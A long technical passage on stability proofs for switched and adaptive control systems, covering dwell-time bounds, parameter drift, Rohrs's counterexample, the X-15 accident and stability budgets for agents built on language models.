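Proving that each control law is stable on its own does not prove that a blend of them is stable. Suppose the first law gives dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂, and the second swaps the roles of x₁ and x₂. Under either law alone, x₁ and x₂ settle to zero. An equal blend gives dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 2x₁. If x₁ and x₂ start at the same nonzero value, both grow exponentially under the blend.

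The standard proof uses one function for all the rules, V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive for every nonzero x. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, give the condition that P must satisfy for every i:

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ is negative definite

V therefore falls under each law from every nonzero state. In the blended loop, dV/dt is the weighted sum of these rates. Terms with positive weights are negative and the rest are zero, so V falls whatever the weights are. If modeling the environment also requires a blend of models, P must satisfy the condition for every pair of model and law that can be active together. Ten models and ten laws can give 100 pairs.

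The proof requires at least one weight to be positive in every state. Suppose the gentle rule's membership reaches zero at an error of 0.4 metres and the firm rule's membership only begins to rise at 0.6. At 0.5 metres the software divides zero by zero. If it handles this by sending a speed command of zero, the robot stops half a metre from its target and stays there. Each matrix still satisfies the condition on P, so only a gap check reveals the error. This check is a query for a state in the operating domain where every membership value is zero.

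The condition on P is also stricter than necessary, since it doesn't depend on where each rule applies. Physical limits or the choice of guards may rule out the worst blends. According to *Stabilization of Itô Stochastic T-S Models via Line Integral* (2020), a single matrix that works for all the local models is hard to find, and non-quadratic functions give less restrictive conditions.

### Two stable modes that diverge together

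Abrupt switching is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Lecture slides from TU Delft give an example with two modes:

- Mode 1: dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂ and dx₂/dt = −100x₁ − x₂
- Mode 2: dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 100x₂ and dx₂/dt = −10x₁ − x₂

When either mode runs alone, the state spirals in towards the target, and its swings shrink by about 63 per cent every second. The controller uses mode 1 when x₁x₂ is negative and mode 2 when it is positive. These rules do not cover the case where x₁x₂ is zero. If the designer changes "negative" to "at most zero", the rule set has full coverage and no conflicts, but the loop diverges.

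This happens because the spirals are stretched into ellipses. In each mode, the system's distance from the target grows by a factor of about three during one quarter turn and shrinks by slightly more during the next. The switching rule always selects the mode that is about to increase this distance. A quarter turn takes about 0.05 seconds, so the distance grows more than a billionfold within a second.

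### Waiting between switches

Switching can't cause this instability if the controller stays in each mode long enough. To calculate how long, engineers give each mode its own Lyapunov function, V. Branicky (1993) introduced this approach for switching systems in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*. Between switches, the active mode's V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt), where γ is the decay rate. At a switch, V can jump by at most a factor of ν. It can jump even though the state doesn't, because the new mode uses a different function.

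After N switches in t seconds,

V(t) ≤ ν^N e^(−γt) V(0)

Now suppose that the number of switches in any period of length t is at most N₀ + t/τ. Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, allows for occasional bursts. Substituting this limit for N gives

V(t) ≤ ν^N₀ e^(−(γ − ln ν/τ)t) V(0)

The right-hand side dies away if γ is larger than ln ν/τ, which means that

τ > ln ν / γ

If V can at most double at a switch and decays at 0.5 per second, the average dwell time must exceed ln 2/0.5, or about 1.39 seconds. Hespanha and Morse proved in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that a sufficient average dwell time exists for every finite set of stable linear modes, whatever the chatter bound. The formula that Shorten and colleagues report also lets the designer require a net decay rate despite the switching. For a net rate of 0.1 per second, the minimum average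 dwell time rises to ln 2/(0.5 − 0.1), or about 1.73 seconds.

For the Delft modes, suitable functions are 10x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + 10x₂². Each decays at exactly 2 per second in its own mode, and a switch can multiply V by at most 10. The average dwell time must therefore exceed ln 10/2, or about 1.15 seconds, whereas the unstable rule switches every 0.05 seconds. The bound is nearly exact here, because switching after every 23 quarter turns (about 1.14 seconds) still makes the distance grow by almost 1 per cent each time. In most applications the bound is more conservative, because V does not increase by the largest possible factor at every switch.

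A fixed dwell time is a stronger restriction than an average one because it forbids bursts entirely. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a minimum that is long enough as a fixed dwell time is too short as an average. An engineer who calculates directly that a loop tolerates switches at least one second apart therefore can't conclude that it tolerates one switch per second on average. Bursts also matter for safety, since with ν = 2 and a chatter bound of 5, the formula allows V to reach 32 times its starting value before it falls.

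These calculations assume that each mode stays the same. A controller that tunes its own parameters changes V's rate of decay as it runs, so it needs the proofs used in adaptive control. For agents built on language models, Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, accept the dwell-time condition for switching alone but consider the main difficulty to be how switching interacts with adaptation and delay.

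### Timers and hysteresis

The simplest way to enforce a dwell time is a timer that blocks the next switch until, say, 1.5 seconds have passed. Hespanha and Morse warn that this can be dangerous in a nonlinear loop, because the timer also keeps an unsuitable controller active. If that controller produces the loop dx/dt = −x + x³ and the state starts at 1.1, the state grows to infinity in 0.9 seconds, before the timer allows another switch.

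Hysteresis uses different thresholds for switching in the two directions. Suppose the robot changes to a docking mode when it is 1 metre from the wall. If it hovers around that distance, a sensor error of a centimetre can make it change modes ten times a second. With hysteresis, it enters docking mode below 1 metre and leaves it only above 1.2 metres. Allowing for a centimetre of sensor error at each end, the robot must travel at least 0.18 metres between switches. This gap enforces a dwell time only if there is a limit on how fast the measured distance can change. At a top speed of 0.1 metres per second, the robot needs at least 1.8 seconds to cross the gap, which satisfies the 1.39-second condition. At a top speed of 2 metres per second, it could cross in 0.09 seconds, which is too short to satisfy the condition.

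Hespanha and Morse analysed a form of hysteresis for a supervisor that chooses among m candidate controllers, each designed for a different model of the environment. The supervisor keeps a score for each model based on its squared prediction errors, in which old errors fade at a rate of 2λ. It switches only when the current model's score is at least 1 + h times the best one. They proved that this switching has an average dwell time of at least

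ln(1 + h) / (2λm)

With three candidates, h = 1 and λ = 0.05 per second, this is about 2.31 seconds. Their proof requires V to keep falling at more than 2λ, which is 0.1 per second here. The relevant minimum in the example is therefore 1.73 seconds, so 2.31 seconds is enough. Unlike a timer, this supervisor can react at once when the current model becomes much worse than another. The proof allows for bounded noise and disturbances but assumes that one of the candidate models matches the real environment exactly.

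### Searching for a Lyapunov function

For a single linear loop dx/dt = Ax, the engineer can find V = xᵀPx by solving the linear equation AᵀP + PA = −I, where I is the identity matrix. The loop is asymptotically stable if and only if the solution P is positive definite, so a failed search proves that the loop is not asymptotically stable.

For several modes or fuzzy rules, the conditions on P become linear matrix inequalities, each of which requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknown entries of P to be positive or negative definite. Convex optimization solvers handle these efficiently and can also prove that no suitable P exists, though Shorten and colleagues note that the approach works poorly with very many modes. If each mode has its own function, the choice of functions changes both ν and γ. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov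 Functions* (2023) uses linear programs to calculate dwell-time bounds from such functions.

For loops described by polynomials, engineers use sum-of-squares programs. It is hard to decide whether a general polynomial is ever negative, but a sum of squares is never negative. The program searches for coefficients of V that allow V and −dV/dt to be written in terms of squares. In the first example, −dV/dt equals x² times (1 − x²). The first factor is a square, and the second is positive exactly when x lies between −1 and 1, so this form shows where V decreases. A neural network can also represent V, but engineers must then verify the conditions over the whole region, not only at the training points.

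Except for a single linear loop, a failed search for a Lyapunov function does not show whether the system is stable, because the search may have covered only quadratic functions when a more complicated one is required. Shorten and colleagues report that linear modes which stay exponentially stable under every possible switching pattern always have a common Lyapunov function, but that its shape can be arbitrarily complex. Even a proof that no quadratic function works does not rule out other functions.

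The engineer may also have set a stricter condition than stability requires. Suppose the designer of the Delft loop reverses the rule, so that mode 1 runs when x₁x₂ is positive and mode 2 when it is negative. No function decreases everywhere under both modes, because such a function would make the original rule stable too. But the reversed loop settles quickly, since each mode now runs only on the parts of its elliptical path that approach the origin. The squared distance x₁² + x₂² proves this loop stable if the engineer requires it to decrease under each mode only where the rule activates that mode. To show that a loop is unstable, the engineer needs positive evidence, such as the quarter turns that triple the distance from the origin under the original rule.

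## Adaptive controllers and the assumptions behind their proofs

A Lyapunov proof for a fixed controller only has to cover the state of the control loop. An adaptive controller also changes its own parameters, and a wrong change to them can make a stable loop unstable, so its proof has to cover the state and the parameters together.

### The simplest adaptive proof

Consider an environment with one state x, which the controller should bring to zero, and one constant a that the designer doesn't know:

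dx/dt = ax + u

If a is positive, x grows exponentially without control. The controller applies u = −kx, which gives dx/dt = −(k − a)x, so x shrinks whenever k is larger than a. The designer can't pick such a k without knowing a, so the adaptation law raises k for as long as x differs from zero:

dk/dt = gx²

The positive constant g sets the speed of adaptation. For the proof, take any number k* above a and let

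V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

Then

dV/dt = −(k − a)x² + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x²

The terms with k cancel, and the remainder is never positive. V therefore never rises, so x and k stay bounded. V also can't fall below zero, so the integral of x² over all time is finite. Since x changes at a limited rate, it must go to zero. The controller never uses k*, which appears only in the proof.

In this loop, x² + (k − a)²/g stays constant throughout a run, so the final k depends on the starting values of x and k. With a = 1, g = 1 and k starting at 0, k ends at 2.41 if x starts at 1 and at 4.16 if x starts at 3. Any constant k above 1 would make x settle. The final k is therefore not a "true" value, and the proof does not show that it is one. The same formula gives the largest value x reaches before it settles. If x starts at 1, it first climbs to 1.41, and if a were 10 it would climb to about 10.

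### Persistent excitation

Once x is close to zero, it carries almost no information about a, so k stops changing. Similarly, the braking robot learns nothing about a wet floor until it brakes.

When a system has several unknown parameters, an adaptive controller may not learn their values even if it issues commands constantly. Suppose a motor's speed is bu + c, where u is the command and b and c are unknown. If the command is always 1 and the speed is always 2, the data fit both b = 2 with c = 0 and b = 1 with c = 1. For a command of 3, the two models predict speeds of 6 and 4.

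Persistent excitation rules this out. Let w be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here (u, 1). The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive constant α such that, over every window of length T, all eigenvalues of the integral of wwᵀ are at least α. Every combination of parameters then has a detectable effect within time T. A constant command fails this test, while one that keeps alternating between 1 and 3 passes. However, controllers are often meant to hold something steady, and an exciting signal disturbs it.

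### A constant push

A constant disturbance d, such as a steady wind, changes the system to dx/dt = −(k − a)x + d. The rate of change of V becomes −(k* − a)x² + xd. If d is positive, this rate is positive whenever x lies between 0 and d/(k* − a), so the proof no longer works, and k can grow forever.

A slow-drift approximation shows how fast. If k changes slowly, x stays close to d/(k − a). Substituting this into the adaptation law gives a rate of gd²/(k − a)² for k, so that, once the start no longer matters,

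k − a ≈ (3gd²t)^(1/3)

For a = 1, g = 1 and d = 1, the drift looks like this:

| Time | k − a | x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5.6 | 0.18 |
| 1 hour | 22.1 | 0.045 |
| 4 hours | 35.1 | 0.028 |

An operator who watches x sees a controller that keeps improving. In the ideal model it would continue to improve, because a larger k only makes x smaller. But suppose that the actuator responds to commands through two lags of 0.05 seconds each, which the designer left out of the model. For constant k, the loop's characteristic equation is then

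0.0025s³ + 0.0975s² + 0.9s + (k − 1) = 0

Routh's stability test shows that the loop settles only if k − 1 lies between 0 and 35.1. After about four hours of apparently normal running, k − 1 passes the upper limit, and x starts to swing about three times a second with growing amplitude. The adaptation law can only raise k, so the swings increase it further and worsen the instability. A push half as strong would delay the instability to about 16 hours but not prevent it. These figures are illustrative and depend on the slow-drift approximation, but the mechanism, called parameter drift, is real.

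Even a disturbance that fades away can cause drift. In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen constructs such a disturbance for a similar loop. The state and the disturbance both tend to zero while the gain grows without limit. By Nguyen's formula, the gain's magnitude reaches almost 190 after 5,000 seconds.

The shop's fraud threshold can drift too. Suppose a new rule sends every refund above $500 to staff, and these refunds alone make up 6 per cent of requests. Staff then see more than the target of 5 per cent whatever the threshold is. The software responds by raising the threshold by at least 0.005 every evening, so a threshold that starts at 0.70 reaches 1 within 60 days. After that, no fraud score is high enough to trigger a review.

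### Rohrs's counterexample

By 1980, control theorists had proved that several adaptive laws were stable for any starting state. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) argued that these proofs rested on an assumption no physical system meets. The designer had to know the environment's relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears. In dx/dt = ax + u, the relative degree is 1. The two actuator lags raise it to 3, and real machines always have such fast dynamics.

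A designer who knew the relative degree could arrange the loop so that its fixed part never shifted a signal's phase by more than 90 degrees. A correction of any strength that passes through such a part still opposes the error on balance. The proofs relied on this property because the adaptive part of the loop can produce corrections of unlimited strength.

An adaptation law multiplies the error by a signal from the loop, integrates the product, and multiplies the result by the same signal. If the error is A sin(ωt + φ) and the signal is b + c sin ωt, their product has a constant part, ½Ac cos φ, whose integral grows in proportion to time. An error of fixed size can therefore produce a correction that keeps growing, which is why Rohrs and colleagues call these parts of the loop infinite-gain operators.

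They describe two routes to instability. In the first, the unmodelled dynamics delay the signal's phase by 180 degrees at some frequency, so the correction reinforces the error. A sine wave at this frequency, in the command or in a disturbance, then grows until the whole loop becomes unstable. The second is parameter drift, for which a persistent disturbance of any frequency, including a constant one, is enough.

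In the simulations, the designer believes that the environment is a first-order lag with a time constant of 1 second and a gain of 2. In truth it also has two well-damped modes that die out about 15 times faster. The transfer function, which describes how the output y responds to the input u, is

y/u = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The controller adapts two parameters, one for the command and one for feedback, so that the output behaves like a lag of a third of a second. The troublesome frequency is 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles per second.

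| Command | Disturbance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | No instability in 20 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within about 70 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seemed to settle, then instability within 10 minutes |
| 0 | 3 | Output settled with an error, then instability within 20 minutes |

If the feedback parameter were constant, this loop would be stable for any value between about −17 and 0.5. The parameter starts at −0.65. In the last two runs, it drifted until the loop became unstable, but in the first run, the loop became unstable while the parameter was still well inside that range.

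Filtering the disturbance delays instability but doesn't prevent it. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains, so reducing the disturbance tenfold makes instability take a hundred times as long to appear. That may be enough for a missile, which flies for minutes, but not for a chemical plant, which runs much longer.

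### Replies to Rohrs

Researchers disagreed from the start about how much the counterexample proved. In their 1983 report of the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practice, because the physical system would eventually become unstable. In the 1985 version, they limited the claim to algorithms as presented in the cited papers and called for work on how the adaptive systems already in use differ from the theoretical ones.

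Karl Johan Åström replied in the same journal to the 1985 paper by Rohrs and colleagues. He agreed that the instabilities were real but attributed them to insufficient excitation. A constant command can determine only one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. The parameters could therefore end up anywhere along a curve, and disturbances pushed them along it until the loop became unstable. A sinusoidal command of low enough frequency and large enough amplitude determines both parameters and removes the problem. Where the designer can't choose the command, Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too low, either adding small test signals or switching adaptation off.

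The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different advice. If infinite gain is the problem, the adaptation law has to change, whereas if poor data is the problem, the law may be fine as long as somebody controls when it runs. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation can help, but warned that an excited loop may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. They also pointed out that their destabilizing sine waves pass the usual test for excitation. The signal has to be rich at frequencies where the model is accurate, and a designer who doesn't know the unmodelled dynamics may not know which frequencies those are.

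In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) considers practitioners' distrust of adaptive control justified and treats the counterexample as one of several failures that theorists needed to explain and fix. Another is bursting, in which a loop that has been quiet for a long time suddenly oscillates and then settles. Anderson also stresses that a model identified from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers. In the example with the actuator lags, data collected at k = 3 hardly reveal the lags, so an engineer relying on a model fitted to those data would wrongly approve k = 40.

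Nguyen, a NASA researcher, reanalysed the simulation with the command at 16.1 radians per second. The loop fails because its phase margin, the extra phase lag it can tolerate, is zero at that frequency. Changing the command frequency or the starting value of the feedback parameter can make the loop stable, so the counterexample does not show that adaptive loops usually fail. But one failure is enough to refute the claim that the proofs cover real machines.

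### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies limit the parameters or add damping to the adaptation law. As Nguyen explains, this replaces the guarantee that the error goes to zero with a guarantee that it stays bounded. The constant push illustrates this loss. In what follows, a, g and d are again 1 unless stated otherwise, and k − a must stay below 35.

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small. If the controller ignores any x below 0.1 in size, k − a stops at about 10 and x stays near 0.1. The designer has to know how large the disturbance can be. With a disturbance of 4, x would not fall to 0.1 until k − a reached about 40, and the loop would become unstable before then.

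Leakage, also called sigma-modification, pulls the parameter back towards zero:

dk/dt = gx² − σk

With σ = 0.001, the push and the leak balance when k − a is about 9.7, which leaves x at about 0.10. But the leak continues when there is no push. If the loop starts at x = 1 and k = 0 with no disturbance, it settles within seconds at k = 2.4. Then k slowly leaks away, and once it falls below 1, x can grow again. In an ideal loop without noise, x stays near zero for about 35 minutes and then jumps to about 0.7, which drives k back up. The leakage that prevents drift has caused this burst. One variant, e-modification, multiplies the leak by the size of the error, so k decays very little while the error is small.

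Parameter projection keeps k inside a range that the designer sets beforehand. A ceiling of 20 leaves x at about 0.05 under the constant push, and a ceiling of 0.85 would have stopped the shop's threshold from drifting to 1. The range must contain a value that works and exclude any that destabilize the loop. If a turned out to be 25, no k up to 20 could stabilize the loop.

Projection also allows stronger proofs. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues add a third term to the Lyapunov function for the state of the unmodelled dynamics. They prove that a linear system stays bounded from any starting state, provided that the controller can measure the whole modelled state and that the unmodelled dynamics satisfy an inequality. Roughly, these dynamics must respond weakly to the input or die out quickly. This requirement becomes stricter as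 the permitted range of the parameters widens, so greater uncertainty about the parameters leaves less room for unmodelled dynamics. They extend the result to time delays, but there the condition essentially requires the environment to be stable without any control.

A limit on how fast k may change does little against drift. Once k − a exceeds 10, k rises by less than 0.01 per second, which most limits would allow. The limit can also be dangerous at the start. If k begins at 0 and may rise by at most 0.1 per second, k takes ten seconds to reach 1. Even without a disturbance, x grows from 1 to about 148 in that time. Rate limits are more useful when the starting parameters already stabilize the loop and the designer wants to give a monitor time to react.

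Nguyen's own remedy, the optimal control modification, adds a damping term that is proportional to a constant ν and grows with the size of the signals. In the limit of very fast adaptation, the loop behaves like a fixed linear one, so an engineer can calculate its phase margin. For Rohrs's simulated environment, ν must exceed 0.117. At ν = 0.426 the phase margin is 45 degrees, and Nguyen's formula implies that the output settles 10 per cent below a constant command. At ν = 1 the margin is 78 degrees and the shortfall is 20 per cent.

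This calculation uses the two fast modes that Rohrs's designer was assumed not to know. The designer could not have calculated the minimum of 0.117 from the first-order model alone. Nguyen acknowledges that robust modifications do not entirely remove the risk when the nature of the uncertainty is not completely known.

Another of Nguyen's examples shows why designers may still accept the loss of accuracy. Under a standard adaptive law with very fast adaptation, a delay of 0.002 seconds made the loop unstable. With ν = 0.2, the loop could tolerate a delay of about 0.28 seconds, but its output settled at 1.5 instead of 1.

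### L1 adaptive control

Fast adaptation corrects errors quickly but tends to make a loop sensitive to delay. L1 adaptive control is meant to avoid this trade-off by estimating quickly and acting more slowly. Suppose the designer wants the loop to behave like dx/dt = −x. The controller treats everything else, (a + 1)x + d, as one unknown signal and tracks it with a fast estimator. It removes the estimate's rapid variations with a low-pass filter, then subtracts the result from its command. The designer can therefore speed up the estimator without making the actuator respond to high frequencies, and can calculate limits on the error both during the transient and after it.

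Critics object that very little adaptation may remain. In this example, let the filter have a bandwidth of ω radians per second. If the estimator is fast enough to be practically perfect, the algebra reduces the controller to

u = −ωx − ω∫x dt

This is a proportional-integral controller, one of the most common types in industry. Its gains are fixed, and neither depends on a. With ω = 10, the loop with the two neglected lags is stable and cancels the constant push completely, but with ω = 40 it is unstable. An engineer could establish both by ordinary linear analysis, without an estimator.

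The objection suggests that the guarantee comes more from the filter than from the adaptation. The method may still be useful, since a fixed controller with known margins may be exactly what the designer needs. However, the designer still needs a bound on the unknown parameter. If a were 15, a filter with ω = 10 would be too slow to stabilize the loop.

### A learned policy as the reference

Engineers can also combine adaptation with reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. For example, a trained policy with fixed parameters might steer a drone while an adaptive law adds a correction that makes the real drone follow the simulated one. The error in the Lyapunov function is then the difference between the states of the real and simulated drones.

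A proof of this kind depends on a matching condition, which requires that some setting of the adaptive parameters cancels the difference exactly. Matsutani and colleagues assume such a condition for their linear systems. If the real drone's motors are weaker than the simulated ones, stronger commands can compensate until the motors reach their limit. If a crosswind pushes the drone in a direction in which it has no thrust, no parameter setting will help.

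Even a perfect match only reproduces what happened in the simulator. If the simulator contained no power lines and the policy's path crosses a real one, the adaptive law will help the drone fly into it.

If the policy keeps learning, the ideal parameters k* may change, and dV/dt gains the extra term −(k − k*)(dk*/dt)/g, which can be positive. Without a limit on how fast the ideal parameters change, the original proof no longer shows that the error disappears or even stays small.

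### The X-15 accident

Nguyen traces the research on robust adaptive control partly to the crash of an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, on 15 November 1967. The crash killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only fatal flight accident of a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

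Only one of the three X-15s carried this system, the MH-96. It predated the Lyapunov-based adaptive laws and was simpler in principle. Its gain determined how strongly the control surfaces reacted to errors in the aircraft's rotation. The system raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. This gave the pilot a nearly constant response in thick and thin air, and the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data.

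NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the system was highly reliable over 65 flights, but that pilot commands and stray signals sometimes lowered the gain at the wrong moment. At other times the gain rose above its critical value, and mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation then led to divergent motions.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give a timeline of the last flight. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported malfunction lights and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. In the following minute, ground control told him three times that he was looking good, while the aircraft slowly turned sideways. Adams switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft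 in thin air, and he seems to have misread an instrument that had two display modes. The aircraft spun through three revolutions and came out in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. After another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky examined the accident using a 2008 simulation of the aircraft and its controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the two surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted sideways, left its planned path near the highest point, and spun into a dive while the adaptive gain oscillated. A modern adaptive controller with a stability proof recovered from the same failure. The researchers concluded that every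 X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller.

That conclusion goes further than the simulation allows. The 80 per cent loss was an assumption chosen to represent the disturbance, and the new controller's design explicitly allows for lost effectiveness. An automatic loop replaced the pilot, so the simulation could not include a misread instrument or poor advice from the ground. It also did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre before the spin or the recovery after it. The later journal article *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) is more cautious and examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

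The other analysis, from the NASA review by Dennehy and colleagues, re-examined both the aircraft's systems and the people involved. In a related paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and simulations of the MH-96. They emphasize that electrical, flight-control and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion.

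Barshi and colleagues present conclusions that give the adaptive system a narrower role than the 2008 simulation did. The arcing started the accident, and management had not required tests that could have revealed the problem. Neither the aircraft's design nor ground control warned Adams that he might face control problems and false data, and the flight could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission when the signs of malfunction were clear. The MH-96 contributed because its gain control let a failure interfere with the pilot's control, and because it was known to oscillate near maximum gain.

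The adaptive system nevertheless destroyed the aircraft, because it moved the control surfaces so rapidly that the resulting loads broke the aircraft apart. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control, but the evidence indicates that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues believe that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations.

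## Stability conditions for agents built on language models

The shop's fraud threshold is a single number, adapted by a formula that its designer chose. An agent built on a language model may adjust its own settings, choose between controllers, wait for slow tools, rearrange its workflow and revise its goals. Control engineers have stability proofs for several of these changes individually, but an agent can make them all at once, and each can reduce the stability margin that another relies on.

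### Five levels of authority

In March 2026, Eslami and Yu proposed a single condition that covers all these changes. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the authority to change parts of the controller while it runs. The braking robot is fully autonomous because nobody steers it, but it has no agency in this sense because it can't alter its own rule. Their scale has five levels, each of which includes the powers of those below it.

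| Level | What the agent may change | Example | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The robot's braking rule | The loop stays fixed |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | The fraud threshold, or notes from earlier conversations | The loop varies over time |
| 3 | Which controller or tool it uses | Sending a doubtful claim to a fraud-checking service | The loop switches between modes |
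| 4 | How its components fit together | Adding a translation step before the policy check | The loop changes its structure |
| 5 | Its goals | Aiming for fewer complaints instead of faster replies | The target itself moves |

The levels describe what the surrounding software permits, so an agent with a frozen language model can reach any level if that software lets the model's output change the agent's settings, tools or goals.

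### The stability budget

Let V be a Lyapunov function for the loop, and suppose that V shrinks at a rate of at least γ while the agent changes nothing. Every change the agent makes can slow this decay or push V back up. The loop is sure to settle if γ is larger than the sum of the losses:

γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + ln ν₁/T₁ + ln ν₂/T₂

- Adaptation costs L₁ρ, where ρ is the highest speed at which the parameters change and L₁ measures how strongly such changes can raise V.
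- Goal revision costs L₂η, which works the same way for goals and other design choices that change gradually.
- Delay costs βτ, where τ is the longest total delay and β is the cost per second of delay.
- Controller switching costs ln ν₁/T₁, where ν₁ is the largest factor by which V can jump at a switch and T₁ is the average dwell time.
- Workflow changes cost ln ν₂/T₂, by the same calculation.

Suppose γ is 1 per second and the agent never changes its goals or workflow. The adaptation term is 0.3 and the delay term is 0.2. V can at most double at a switch, and the agent switches every 2 seconds on average, which adds ln 2/2, or about 0.35. The total is 0.85, which is less than γ, so the condition holds. If the delay doubles, the total rises to 1.05 and the proof no longer applies, though the loop may still be stable. The designer can restore the guarantee by making the agent wait more than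 2.31 seconds between switches on average, or by reducing the adaptation term below 0.25.

The delay term can be large because Eslami and Yu add up the time the agent takes to compute an action, adapt, call tools, switch, rearrange its workflow and revise its goals, and then use the worst case. If a tool usually answers in 2 seconds but sometimes takes 30, the term has to allow for 30 unless a time-out cuts the call short.

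The budget also creates a coordination problem. One team's software might tune the fraud threshold while another supplier's agent chooses the tools. Each could stay within limits that look reasonable, but together they could exceed γ. Neither the team nor the supplier has the information to notice. Eslami and Yu suggest a shared budget or a supervisor that regulates all the components.

The published theorem behind the full budget is flawed because two of its assumptions conflict. One makes V at least proportional to the squared size of the parameters and goals, so V can't approach zero while any of them stays nonzero. The other requires V to shrink towards zero when the parameters and goals are frozen. Both can hold only if the frozen values are all zero. A narrower theorem in the same paper, which covers only adaptation and switching, avoids this conflict because its V depends only on the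 size of the environment's state. A similar change would probably repair the full theorem without changing the budget, but the proof would then show that the environment and the agent's memory settle, not that the parameters and goals do.

### Simulations without a language model

Eslami and Yu tested their conditions on simulated systems with two state variables and no language model. In the main example, the controller switches between two modes that are each stable on their own. V decays at 0.609 per second and can grow by a factor of 2.2 at a switch. Without delay or adaptation, the formula therefore requires a dwell time of ln 2.2/0.609, or about 1.30 seconds.

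According to the paper's text, the stability map shows that the simulated loop became unstable at dwell times below about 1.2 seconds, which is consistent with a slightly cautious guarantee. But the map's caption gives a boundary near 1.35 seconds. If the caption is right, the loop was unstable at some dwell times that satisfied the formula.

The decay rate may explain the discrepancy. The simulated system also contains a delayed feedback term. When the delay is zero, this term acts immediately and changes how fast each mode settles. The published matrices imply that the slower mode then settles at only about 0.10 per second. With that rate and the same jump factor, the formula would require almost 8 seconds, so the close match between 1.30 and 1.2 may be a coincidence.

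Longer delays required longer dwell times in the simulation, as the theory predicts. With the paper's value of 2.5 for β, the formula requires a dwell time of 2.2 seconds when the delay is 0.1 seconds. If the delay exceeds about 0.24 seconds, no dwell time is long enough to guarantee stability.

Two further runs combined switching, delay and adaptation:

| | Run that settled | Run that diverged |
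|---|---|---|
| Decay rate γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Margin left | +0.217 | −4.662 |

Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of the margin reliably warns of instability. Two runs with margins so far from zero can't establish this, and a negative margin only means that the theorem gives no guarantee. The runs also provide little evidence about adaptation. In the published equations, the adapting parameter follows the state but never influences it, so the adaptation cost, the largest in the second run, could not have caused the divergence.

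### A slow supervisor above a fast loop

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs that give the language model a smaller role. A fast controller with its own stability proof runs the machine, often making a decision every few milliseconds. The language model sets some of that controller's parameters, such as its target, limits or mode, every few seconds or minutes. The controller uses the latest values until new ones arrive.

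For example, a language model could read the instruction "leave room for a trolley" and choose how far from the wall the robot should park. The parking controller would then drive to that distance. Du and Chan match the model's weaknesses to problems that engineers already know from control over unreliable networks:

| Language model | Control problem | Parking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answer | Delay | The target reflects what the robot saw 3 seconds ago |
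| Failed call | Lost message | The robot keeps its previous target |
| Output made of text tokens | Rounding | The target can be 0.5 or 0.6 metres but nothing in between |
| Plausible but wrong answer | Bounded disturbance | The target is 0.8 metres when it should be 0.5 |

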